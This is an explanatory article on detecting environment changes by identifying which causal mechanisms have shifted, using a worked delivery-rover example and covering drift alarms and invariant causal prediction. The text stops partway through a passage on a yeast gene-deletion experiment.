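# Detecting a new environment by identifying which causal mechanisms have changed

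## Causal mechanisms and what it means for an environment to change

Identifying a mechanism shift means using data to work out which cause-and-effect relations in a system differ between two settings. The problem comes up whenever people train an agent or fit a model in one setting and use it in another, such as when they move a robot from a simulator to the real world or use one hospital's clinical risk score at another. Many methods in statistics and machine learning can detect that new data differ from old data. Finding the source of the difference usually also requires some knowledge of what causes what, and much of the work on this problem uses causal graphs.

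*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a delivery rover. (A POMDP is a standard model of planning for an agent that cannot observe the whole state of its environment.) The rover learned its policy and its world model, which predicts how the environment responds to its actions, on city streets in a temperate climate. When it moves somewhere with different friction, visibility or mechanical stress, its deliveries get worse, and a conventional planner cannot identify which part of the environment is responsible.

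### Graphs and mechanisms

A simplified model of that rover has only three yes/no variables per delivery: whether the ground is wet (W), whether the wheels slip (S) and whether the rover arrives late (D). Wet ground makes slipping more likely, and slipping makes lateness more likely. Wet ground affects lateness only through slipping. A causal graph is a diagram with no loops that has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, so the graph here is W → S → D. The direct causes of a variable are called its parents.

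Each variable has a causal mechanism, the rule that sets it given its direct causes, written P(X | parents of X). Wet ground has no parents in this graph, so its mechanism is just P(W). Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the joint distribution of everything the rover records:

P(W, S, D) = P(W) × P(S | W) × P(D | S)

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) call this the causal factorisation in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. It extends to any number of variables, with one factor for each.

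In training the ground is wet on a fifth of deliveries, so P(W) = 0.2. The wheels slip on half of the wet deliveries and a tenth of the dry ones: P(S | wet) = 0.5 and P(S | dry) = 0.1. A delivery with a slip is late with probability P(D | slip) = 0.8, and one without a slip with probability P(D | no slip) = 0.1. Those five numbers fix everything else, including the overall rates of slipping and lateness:

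P(S) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

P(D) = 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.226

Probability theory also allows the reverse factorisation, P(D) × P(S | D) × P(W | S), which is exactly as accurate for the training data. A late delivery involved a slip with probability 0.64, and a slip happened on wet ground with probability 0.56. Both probabilities are useful for prediction, but neither corresponds to a physical process, since being late does not make wheels slip.

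The graph also rests on the assumption that there is no hidden common cause, which is an unmeasured variable that affects two or more of the measured ones. An unmeasured heavy load that made the rover both slip and drive slowly would violate this assumption. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, warn that this is a strong assumption to make in applications.

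### Interventions and environments

An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms. A person, the agent or nature can carry it out. A hard intervention forces a variable to a fixed value, which cuts the arrows from its parents. If a technician lifts the rover over a bad patch, S is "no" whatever the ground is like. A soft intervention changes the probabilities and usually leaves the arrows in place. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives examples from genetics, where knocking a gene out completely is a hard intervention and silencing it is a soft one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use a slightly broader definition that lets a soft intervention change a variable's parents too, as long as no loop appears.

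An environment is a setting in which every mechanism stays fixed. The data can still vary within one environment. For example, it can rain on Monday and not on Tuesday, and the environment changes only when the probability of rain does. Perry and colleagues define each new environment as the same causal graph with some subset of its mechanisms replaced. The changed set is the set of variables whose mechanisms differ between the two environments. A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the training data and the new data, whereas a mechanism shift is a difference in one particular mechanism.

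Each of the rover's three new environments replaces a single mechanism. Environment A is rainier. In environment B, the tyres have worn down. In environment C, a road has closed, and the detour makes deliveries late half the time even when the rover doesn't slip.

| | Training | A: rainier | B: worn tyres | C: closed road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(W) | 0.2 | **0.7** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P(S), wet ground | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.7** | 0.5 |
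| P(S), dry ground | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.3** | 0.1 |
| P(D), after a slip | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(D), no slip | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.5** |
| Overall P(S) | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Overall P(D) | 0.226 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.554 |
| Changed set | – | {W} | {S} | {D} |

The changed set in C is {D} even though only one of D's two probabilities changed, because D's mechanism is the whole rule P(D | S).

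Some shifts fit this scheme badly. Richens and Everitt mention two: a change in which variables exist, and selection bias, as when an operator starts logging only the deliveries that customers complained about. Identifying a new mechanism also does not fully determine what event produced it. Ceriscioli and Mohan imagine someone tampering with a fair coin so that it lands heads three times in four. The tampering could leave every would-be head alone and turn half the tails into heads, or it could turn all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails, and the new mechanism would be the same.

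### Two assumptions about how mechanisms change

The first assumption is that mechanisms are independent of one another. Schölkopf and colleagues take this to mean that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Worn tyres do not alter the weather, and rainfall records give no information about tread depth. The variables can still be dependent even though the mechanisms are independent, and W and S are in fact strongly correlated. The idea is much older than machine learning, and Schölkopf and colleagues trace it to the economists Trygve Haavelmo and Herbert Simon.

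Their example uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, and the two countries have different mixes of altitudes. The joint distributions of altitude and temperature may therefore differ considerably, but P(temperature | altitude) should be nearly the same in both countries because the physics is the same. This is an example of invariance, which means that a conditional distribution is the same in every environment compared. The reverse factorisation uses P(altitude | temperature), which is not stable in this way.

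*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) illustrates the asymmetry with an example in which a child picks start positions X and a device measures a speed Y. An older child tends to pick higher positions, which changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). Changing P(Y) without changing P(X | Y) would require coordinated changes to both the child's behaviour and the measuring device.

The second assumption, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that a new environment usually differs from the old one in only a few mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues state it for small shifts, which they expect to affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation. Perry and colleagues give a weaker, formal version: in a system of d variables, at least one mechanism but fewer than d must change. How often real shifts are sparse is an empirical question. The rover's environments satisfy both versions by construction, since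 one of the three mechanisms changes in each.

The hypothesis applies only to the causal factorisation. In environment A, where only the rain has changed, all three factors of the backwards version change: P(D) rises from 0.226 to 0.366, the probability of a slip given lateness from 0.64 to 0.83, and the probability of wet ground given a slip from 0.56 to 0.92. If an agent had stored its knowledge in that form, every factor would be slightly wrong.

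### One symptom, two causes

Environments A and B have the same rates of slipping and lateness. Slips rise from 0.18 to 0.38 in both, by different routes:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38

B: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

Since P(D | S) is the same in A and B, the probability of lateness is 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.1 = 0.366 in both. The entire joint distribution of S and D is also identical, so an operator who logs only slips and arrival times could collect data for years without being able to tell rain from worn tyres. The changed set is therefore not identifiable from S and D alone, where identifiable means determined uniquely by the distribution of the data, given the stated assumptions and unlimited data. If the operator adds a moisture sensor and the graph is known, the changed set becomes identifiable, because the probability of slipping on dry ground stays at 10% in A but rises to 30%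 in B.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Taking a route that stays dry would lower the probability of lateness in A to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, below the training rate of 0.226, but in B only to 0.31. New tyres would restore the training rate in B but do nothing in A, where the tyres were fine. Neither remedy helps much in C, where a rover that never slipped would still be late half the time.

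Machine learning has its own names for shifts, but they don't always distinguish A from B. For a model that predicts Y from X, covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, and concept shift means that P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. A is a covariate shift and B is a concept shift for a model that predicts slips from wet ground, but both are covariate shifts for a model that predicts lateness from slips. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that this taxonomy ignores causal structure, so one label can cover several situations that need different solutions.

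In their invented but realistic example, a sepsis prediction model works well at the hospital that developed it but fails at a second hospital, where the input data have a different distribution. The investigators try importance weighting, a standard correction that gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but it barely helps. The model fails because the second hospital's monitoring equipment is different and produces different readings for the same patient, so the right fix is to calibrate the measurements.

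*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar ambiguity in deployed prediction models, where the same shift can come from a changed population or from a fault in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved estimates of both the model's current performance and the gain from a repair.

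### What to keep, what to relearn, what to stop trusting

Once the rover has diagnosed that the mechanism for S has changed in environment B, it can keep P(W) and P(D | S) but must relearn P(S | W), which is two of its five numbers. Predictions that depend on the changed mechanism are no longer reliable. The rover's model gives a 0.17 probability of lateness on dry ground and 0.45 on wet ground, but the true values are now 0.31 and 0.59. Its estimate that a delivery with a slip will be late 80% of the time is still right. In environment A, the predictions of lateness from wet or dry ground still hold, but the overall rate of lateness and any inference from a slip back to the state of the ground do not.

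An agent that doesn't know which mechanism has changed can keep everything it has learned, which leaves the changed part wrong, or relearn everything, which may fix that part but damage what was still correct. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows both problems in TD-MPC2, a published world model for simulated robots, by reversing the effect of one motor. Before the change, a decoder that read the model's frozen internal state predicted the direction of an action's effect correctly 92% of the time. For the reversed motor, accuracy fell to 6%. Updating the whole decoder on the new data raised it to 69% but also raised the error on responses that had not changed from 0.673 to 1.460 on a normalised scale. A selective update first used five states per motor to identify the reversed one, and did so correctly in all nine runs. Accuracy then reached 95%,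 and the error on the unchanged responses stayed at 0.673.

This diagnosis was easy because it only required choosing between two hypotheses about the motors. The experiment therefore shows that knowing which mechanisms changed is useful, more than that finding them is easy. Zhang and colleagues also point out that average performance is a poor measure of whether an update has worked. When only a few of a model's many mechanisms have changed, missing one of those changes barely affects the average.

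Richens and Everitt prove that any agent able to do well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The theorem covers tasks in which the agent's decision does not influence the environment, so it excludes a rover that steers. It is also stated for one policy per shift, as if the agent already knew which shift had occurred. A causal model makes good adaptation possible, but the agent still has to identify which shift has occurred.

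The right graph doesn't always make relearning faster, either. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared a model that runs from cause to effect with one that runs backwards. The causal model adapted faster by a large factor after an intervention on the cause, but the backwards model was systematically faster in some settings after an intervention on the effect.

### Where an agent's interaction can change

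The rover's three variables describe only the world outside it. An agent also has sensors, a policy, a means of executing that policy, and a reward. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) break one step of interaction into five components, any of which can change. They tried each change separately in a gridworld, a simulated 30-by-30 board on which an agent walks past obstacles to a target.

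| Component | Change in the gridworld | A rover counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial state | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | More deliveries begin on wet ground (environment A) |
| Observation | The agent's local view shifts by one cell along both axes | The slip sensor misses some slips |
| Execution of the policy | The agent picks actions from rounded scores instead of exact ones | A cheaper chip rounds the steering commands |
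| Transitions | Obstacles that stood still now move one cell per step | Worn tyres or a closed road (environments B and C) |
| Reward | Moving costs more, hitting an obstacle costs less, and the target pays less | The operator raises the penalty for lateness |

Changes in the agent's policy through learning do not count as shifts in this scheme, and neither do changes in the data that an unchanged rule produces. For example, a shift occurs if obstacles start moving one cell per step, but if they have always done so, their movement is part of the environment.

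How well an agent recovers depends on which component changed. When Wibowo and colleagues changed the transitions in the middle of training, DQN, a common learning algorithm, recovered better from this change than from any of the other four. For PPO, another common algorithm, the same change was the most harmful of the five. Which component changed also affects what the agent has to relearn. According to *AdaRL* (2021), a method for transferring policies between environments, the optimal policy stays the same if only the observation function changes. A rover with a faulty slip sensor would then need to relearn how to read the sensor but not how to drive.

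Knowing which of the five components changed is less specific than knowing which set of mechanisms changed. Worn tyres and a closed road both count as transition changes, although they call for different repairs. Ceriscioli and Mohan make the finer distinction by applying the causal factorisation to the transition rule, writing it as a product with one factor for each state variable. Changes in different components can also hide each other. For example, a change in the starting position and a mirrored camera can together leave the distribution of observations unchanged. Wibowo and colleagues introduced every shift in their gridworld themselves, so they knew its source. They leave open the problem of identifying an unknown source from observed interaction data.

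## Detecting that something has changed

Before an agent or its operators can work out which mechanism has changed, they usually need an alarm to detect that something has changed. Most alarms don't use a causal graph. They compare new data with training data and indicate only whether there is good evidence that the two differ. Some compare whole batches, some add up evidence one observation at a time, and some monitor the errors of the agent's world model.

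### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test takes a batch of old records and a batch of new ones, and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. For records with many columns, a common statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two records, from 1 if they are identical down towards 0 if they are far apart:

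MMD² = (average similarity of two old records) + (average similarity of two new records) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new record)

If nothing has changed, the three averages roughly agree and their total is near zero. To control false alarms, the operator shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recomputes the total after each shuffle. The alarm fires if the total under the real labels exceeds 95% of the shuffled totals, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

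Another option is to train a classifier on half of the data to tell old records from new ones, then test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should do no better than chance, so the operator checks whether its accuracy is significantly above 50%. The classifier also identifies the new records that look least like the old ones, which a human can then inspect.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the best-known early comparison of such tests, using simulated shifts in two image datasets. The old-versus-new classifier detected 21% of the shifts from 100 new images and 67% from 10,000. The best method, which tested whether the distribution of an ordinary image classifier's outputs had changed, detected 47% and 79% from the same numbers of images. The tests rarely detected mild noise, even with 10,000 images, but they did find a difference between the official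 training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes were drawn slightly differently. That difference did not hurt the classifier.

More recent work has tested these methods on changes in a conditional distribution and at industrial scale. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, closely reproduced the older results, then used artificial data streams in which P(Y | X) changes but P(X) doesn't. Tests of one column at a time missed every change in four of the five families of streams, and succeeded in the fifth because of a flaw in the data generator. Kernel tests on all the columns together, including Y, caught every change.

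Pullu and colleagues also injected changes into a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish e-commerce company. When the changes were strong, a fast version of the kernel test flagged 80.4% of the affected windows of data, with false alarms on 3.2% of the unaffected windows. When the changes flipped fewer than 0.6% of the labels, no test was reliable. One column-by-column test flagged every window, changed or not, because some columns held identifiers that naturally differed from the reference sample.

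Even a reliable alarm may not indicate a problem. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies pretrained models for tabular data, reports that a shift statistic also raised alarms on harmless shifts in four datasets. The loss of accuracy depends on how far the data have moved towards cases that the model gets wrong, and no statistic can measure that directly without labels. As a partial remedy, the paper also requires a drop in the model's confidence before raising an alarm, which can remove alarms but never add any. If labels arrive, an operator can monitor the running average error, as in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), and raise an alarm only when it goes too far above its normal level.

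### Adding up evidence over time

A rover produces one delivery at a time, and waiting for a full batch costs time. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which dates from 1954, updates a running total after every observation. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to agents. If p₀ is the distribution before the change and p₁ the distribution after it, then

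L = log [p₁(observation) / p₀(observation)]

new total = max(0, old total + L)

Suppose the operator monitors slips and wants to detect a rise in their rate from 0.18 to 0.38, as in environments A and B. Each slip then adds log(0.38/0.18) = 0.75 to the total, and each delivery without a slip subtracts 0.28. The total keeps falling back to zero before the change and tends to climb afterwards. The alarm fires when the total passes |log α|, a threshold that guarantees at most α false alarms per observation on average. For at most one false alarm per thousand deliveries, the threshold is 6.9.

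The expected delay is approximately |log α| divided by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p₁ and p₀, a measure of how different two distributions are. For the rover in environment A, that works out as follows:

| Variable monitored | Rate before and after | KL divergence | Expected delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wet ground | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.58 | 12 deliveries |
| Slip | 0.18 → 0.38 | 0.11 | 62 deliveries |
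| Lateness | 0.226 → 0.366 | 0.05 | 138 deliveries |

The signal gets weaker at each step down the causal chain, so monitoring the variable whose mechanism changed detects the change more than ten times as fast as monitoring lateness. In environment B, where the tyres have worn down, monitoring wet ground would never detect anything, and the other two delays would be the same as in A. An agent can also shorten the delay by choosing actions that make a change easier to see.

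These guarantees assume that the operator knows the distributions before and after the change, even though the change hasn't happened yet. In practice p₁ is a guess or a learned model, and a poor one can delay or prevent the alarm.

Batch tests can also run continuously, but then false alarms accumulate. If an operator tests the rover's three variables separately every day at the 5% level, false alarms will occur on up to 15% of days, or about one day a week. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which restores the intended rate but makes real changes harder to detect.

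In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing had changed. With 50 records a day, the population stability index, a measure popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records, it raised one on fewer than two days. An MMD test with default settings almost never gave a false alarm, but it missed nearly all the changes that Singh injected into one column. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the study's tables list identical counts with and without it.

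Window size involves a similar trade-off. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that larger windows generally detect more shifts but take longer to fill. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), all 800 shifted data streams eventually set off the alarm, but 68 did so before the shift had happened, and in 45 cases an unshifted control stream also set off a false alarm.

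### Alarms on prediction error

An agent with a world model can test for a change by predicting the next state from the current state and action, then comparing the prediction with the state it observes. The test statistic is the size of the error. The operator usually sets the threshold for flagging a change using errors on fresh data from the training environment.

A large error can mean that a mechanism has changed, or only that the situation is hard to predict. Suppose the rover's model predicts slips from the state of the ground, and we measure its error as surprise in bits, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The average surprise is 0.58 bits in training. It rises to 0.84 in environment A because there is more wet ground, where slips are harder to predict, but the model's slip probabilities are still exactly right. In environment B it rises to 1.08, and the whole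 increase over training comes from dry ground. On wet ground the model gives a slip even odds, so the surprise is always one bit, even if P(S | wet) changes.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, designed an alarm that needs no hand-tuned threshold. They mainly used DreamerV2, a world model that represents the current situation as a probability distribution over a compact internal state. It can compute that distribution from the history so far, from the current camera image, from both or from neither. The alarm fires when

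KL(both ‖ history only) > KL(both ‖ neither) − KL(both ‖ image only)

The left side is the surprise, which measures how much the image changes the model's prediction from history. The right side measures how much the image helps when the model has no history. In a familiar environment, the surprise is small and the image is informative. An image the model cannot interpret tends to raise the left side and lower the right.

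Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds, Atari games and robot simulations, then changed the environments and recorded 300 episodes in each changed version without retraining the agents. Their method's false-positive rate in unchanged environments was at most 1%. An older method that combines an ensemble of predictors with CUSUM had an average false-positive rate of about 30% on the Atari games and robot simulations, even after tuning for each environment.

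Some changes were much easier to detect than others. The study measures detection by AUC, the probability that a score from after a change is higher than a normal score, where 0.5 is chance. When the cars in one Atari game became invisible, the alarm came almost immediately and the AUC was at least 0.99. Changes in friction, the closest match to the rover's worn tyres, gave AUCs between 0.75 and 0.99, depending on the robot and the direction of the change. When the damping changed on a four-legged robot, the AUC was only 0.51, and the older method did no better.

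A detector can also flag parts of the old environment that the agent never explored. In one grid world, the agent had always walked through a door from left to right, so it had never seen the view back through the door. Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal, but the detector mostly flagged this unfamiliar view. Its accuracy was 49% and rose to 91% when they trained the agent from both sides of the map.

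*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Each fault began a third of the way through an episode. The detector with the highest average AUC (0.874) used an ensemble to sample many possible next states and took the smallest error among them as its score. The best detectors reached an AUC of at least 0.998 on sensor noise and sensor dropout. The hardest fault to detect changed the dynamics only when the lander fired its main engine, and the best AUC on it was 0.636.

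A good AUC did not guarantee a timely alarm. The ensemble's threshold was the largest error it had made on normal data. This kept false alarms down, but the alarm took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334. CUSUM, applied without the known distributions that its guarantees require, scored 0.495.

Mittag and colleagues also found that many detectors' scores drift upwards during a normal episode, so a detector can do well when late scores are compared with early ones even if it hasn't detected a change. One detector had an AUC of 0.90 by that comparison, but 0.54 when they compared each score with one from the same moment of a fault-free episode. Earlier results that lack this control may therefore be too optimistic.

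In a follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. Their new detector compares how well one model predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous one. It reached an AUC of 0.958, but a version with only the forward model did about as well, and they recommend that simpler version. Much of the benefit came from averaging the score over 20 steps. The 0.958 figure covers only the four faults they could calibrate in every environment: three kinds of corrupted sensor data and a stuck actuator. It is therefore weak evidence about how well the detector finds changes in the physics, such as worn tyres.

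Simple statistics can detect changes well. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only an episode's average and its kernel similarity to a summary of the training data, and matched or beat more elaborate detectors with about 600 times less computation. Such a detector doesn't represent mechanisms separately, so it can't identify which one changed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

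The standard names for shifts look like a diagnosis, but they depend on which variable the model predicts. A graph with one cause and one effect has only two mechanisms, P(cause) and P(effect | cause). For the rover's wet ground and slips:

| Mechanism that changed | Predicting slips from wet ground | Predicting wet ground from slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(W), as in A | Covariate shift | Label shift |
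| P(S \| W), as in B | Concept shift | No name under the strict definitions |

The last cell has no strict name because, in B, the slip rate changes and the probability of wet ground given a slip falls from 0.56 to 0.37. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines concept shift more loosely, as a change in both P(Y | X) and P(X | Y). Under that definition, B counts as concept shift in either direction.

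Predicting causes from effects is common. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of handwriting recognition, where the digit that someone intends to write causes the image. The paper also shows that if we see only the effect but know that P(effect | cause) is unchanged, we can calculate the new distribution of the cause from that of the effect. This requires that different distributions of the cause always produce different distributions of the effect.

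Suppose the rover's moisture sensor breaks and the slip rate rises to 0.38. An operator who assumes label shift would solve 0.5p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.38 and conclude that the ground is wet on 70% of deliveries. That is correct in A, but in B the true figure is still 20%.

Even a correctly labeled shift can have several possible causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists faulty sensors, unexpected weather and biased sampling as sources of covariate shift. A hidden common cause can also make one kind of shift look like another. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment that sicker patients are more likely to receive. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, P(recovery | treatment) can change too, which looks like concept shift even though the treatment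 works as before.

### What the rover's alarms miss

Whether an alarm fires depends on which variables it monitors. The table adds a fourth environment to A, B and C. In the new environment, wetter weather raises P(W) to 0.7, but new tyres lower P(S | wet) to 0.24 and P(S | dry) to 0.04. The table's entries assume unlimited data.

| Monitored | A: rainier | B: worn tyres | C: closed road | Rainier, with new tyres |
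| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lateness | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Silent |
| W and S together | Alarm | Alarm | Silent | Alarm |
| S and D together | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Silent |
| W, S and D together | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

A monitor of lateness fires in both A and B but doesn't distinguish between them. A monitor of wet ground and slips doesn't fire in C, because the closed road affects only lateness.

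In the fourth environment, two mechanisms have changed and their effects cancel:

P(S) = 0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.18

Since P(D | S) is unchanged, the probability of lateness stays at 0.226, and the joint distribution of slips and lateness is the same as in training. But the rover's world model is now wrong about wet ground. It gives a 0.45 probability of lateness there, when the true value is now 0.27, so the rover may keep detouring around ground that its new tyres handle well.

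Monitoring all three variables together catches every case, but the alarm is the same each time. The operator has to test each mechanism separately to find out whether the weather, the tyres or the road has changed.

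## Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction is a method for finding the direct causes of one chosen variable, the target, by comparing data from several environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, designed it for cases where the causal graph is unknown. The method checks which of the target's conditional distributions are the same in every environment. If none are, one likely explanation is that the target's own mechanism has changed, which an operator could not learn from a general alarm.

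### The method and its guarantee

The user picks a target Y and treats the other measured variables as candidate causes. The method has four steps:

1. List every subset Z of the candidates, including the empty set.
2. For each Z, test whether P(Y | Z) is the same in all the environments, at a significance level α such as 5%. With two environments this is a conditional two-sample test, which allows P(Z) to differ. For the empty set, the test compares P(Y).
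3. Keep the subsets that pass.
4. Output the variables that belong to every subset that passed. If no subset passed, output the empty set.

Suppose that Y's mechanism is the same in every environment and that there are no hidden common causes. Then P(Y | parents of Y) is invariant, so a valid test rejects the true set of parents with probability at most α. Whenever the true set passes, the output can't include anything outside it, because the output contains only variables that belong to every passing subset. Therefore

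P(output contains only parents of Y) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any number of subsets. Mistakes about the other subsets can remove true parents from the output, but they can't add a false one as long as the true set has passed. The user also doesn't need to know what made the environments differ. Any number of other mechanisms may have changed, in any way, as long as Y's has not.

The guarantee covers only false positives. An empty output always satisfies it, so a method that never found anything would satisfy it too.

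### The rover's accepted sets

If lateness is the target, the candidates are wet ground (W) and slips (S), which give four subsets to test. The table shows the probabilities each test compares, assuming unlimited data.

| Subset | Probability of lateness | Training | A: rainier | B: worn tyres | C: closed road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | Overall | 0.226 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.554 |
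| {W} | Wet / dry ground | 0.45 / 0.17 | 0.45 / 0.17 | 0.59 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.53 |
| {S} | Slip / no slip | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.5 |
| {W, S} | Slip / no slip, on either ground | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.5 |

With data from training and A, the subsets {W}, {S} and {W, S} pass. No variable belongs to all three, so the output is empty. More rain makes wet ground more common without changing how wet ground leads to lateness, so these data can't distinguish the direct cause from the indirect one.

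Adding B breaks the link between wet ground and lateness, which eliminates {W}. The subsets {S} and {W, S} still pass, and the output is {S}, which is correct. Training and B would have been enough without A. Similarly, Peters and colleagues prove that for linear models with some graphs, a single intervention on the parent closest to the target is enough to identify all of the target's parents.

### When no subset passes

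With C added, the test rejects every subset, because the closed road has changed the mechanism for lateness. If that mechanism had been the same in every environment and the other assumptions had held, {S} would have passed with probability at least 1 − α. Rejecting every subset is therefore an alarm for a change in the lateness mechanism, with a false-alarm rate of at most α. Unlike an alarm on the overall lateness rate, this one goes off only when C is in the data.

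The other possible explanation is that an assumption has failed. Suppose the rover sometimes carries a heavy load, an unmeasured common cause of slips and lateness. A slip is then evidence of a heavy load. In B, worn tyres cause many more slips on their own, so a slip is weaker evidence of a heavy load, and P(D | S) changes even though the mechanism for lateness has not. All four subsets fail, as they do when the road closes.

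The same hidden load has a milder effect in A. There {S} fails, but {W} and {W, S} pass, so the output is {W}, which is only an indirect cause of lateness. Peters and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the output contains only direct or indirect causes of the target even when there are hidden common causes, provided that no causal effects cancel out exactly.

They also suggest a method for when the target's mechanism may have changed in a few environments. The user assumes that it changed in at most V of them, and accepts a subset if it passes with some V environments left out. For the rover with training, A, B and C, and V = 1, the subsets {S} and {W, S} pass if the user leaves out C, and no other subset passes whichever environment is left out. The output is again {S}, and the mechanism for lateness changed in C, the omitted environment.

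Total rejection is also only as reliable as the underlying test. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, measured how often several tests rejected invariant sets. At a nominal rate of 5%, two natural test designs did so 49% and 100% of the time, and even the best design exceeded 5%. An operator using either of those two designs would often conclude that a mechanism had changed when none had.

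### Empty outputs and missed causes

An empty output can mean that no subset passed, that the passing subsets had no variable in common, or that the empty set itself passed. The empty set passes when the environments are too similar, or when changes cancel out. In the environment with more rain and new tyres, the overall rate of lateness is the same as in training, so comparing those two environments identifies no causes.

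Patel works out exactly which subsets pass when the environments are varied enough: those that contain all the target's parents and none of its effects, direct or indirect. The true set of parents is the smallest of these. The result depends on two separate conditions:

- Every subset that lacks a parent must give a different P(Y | Z) in some environment. Training and A violate this condition for lateness, since {W} passes without S.
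- Every subset that contains an effect of the target must do so too. Training and A violate this one when slips are the target, since {W, D} passes even though lateness is an effect of slipping. The output is still correct in this case, because {W} passes as well and removes D.

*Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) takes the invariant subsets that have no smaller invariant subset inside them and outputs their union instead of their intersection. It is meant to find all the target's causes, including indirect ones. From training and A, it would correctly output both wet ground and slips.

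*Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) proposes "defining sets", which are minimal sets that share at least one variable with every passing subset. With high probability, at least one member of a defining set is a parent. The paper applies this method to United Nations data on fertility rates, with nine candidate causes and six continents as the environments. Three subsets passed, but no variable appeared in all three. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained infant mortality along with other variables. The two mortality rates are so closely correlated that either can substitute for the other, and together they form a defining set. The data therefore suggest that child mortality affects fertility, but they don't show which measure matters.

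Missed causes were also common in simulations with known causes. Heinze-Deml and colleagues scored the overlap between the output and the true parents from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.4, but this included targets with no parents, for which an empty output scores 1. The score was at most about a third for targets with one parent and about a tenth for targets with three. The false positive rate stayed near or below the guaranteed limit of 5%.

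The original simulations showed the same trade-off. Peters and colleagues compared several methods in 100 linear settings. Invariant causal prediction was the best at recovering the exact set of parents in 23 settings, while LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise, was the best in 54. But invariant causal prediction kept its rate of false selections to 5%, while the rates for all the other methods reached 40% or more.

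### The gene-deletion experiment

Peters and colleagues also tested the method on measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, looking for pairs in which one gene's activity affects the other's. One environment consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast. The other came from 1,479 strains, each with a different gene deleted.

They counted a predicted pair as correct if the target gene's activity fell within the lowest or highest 1% of its usual range in the strain that lacked the proposed cause. They had kept that strain out of the data used for the prediction. About 9.2% of random pairs meet this criterion.

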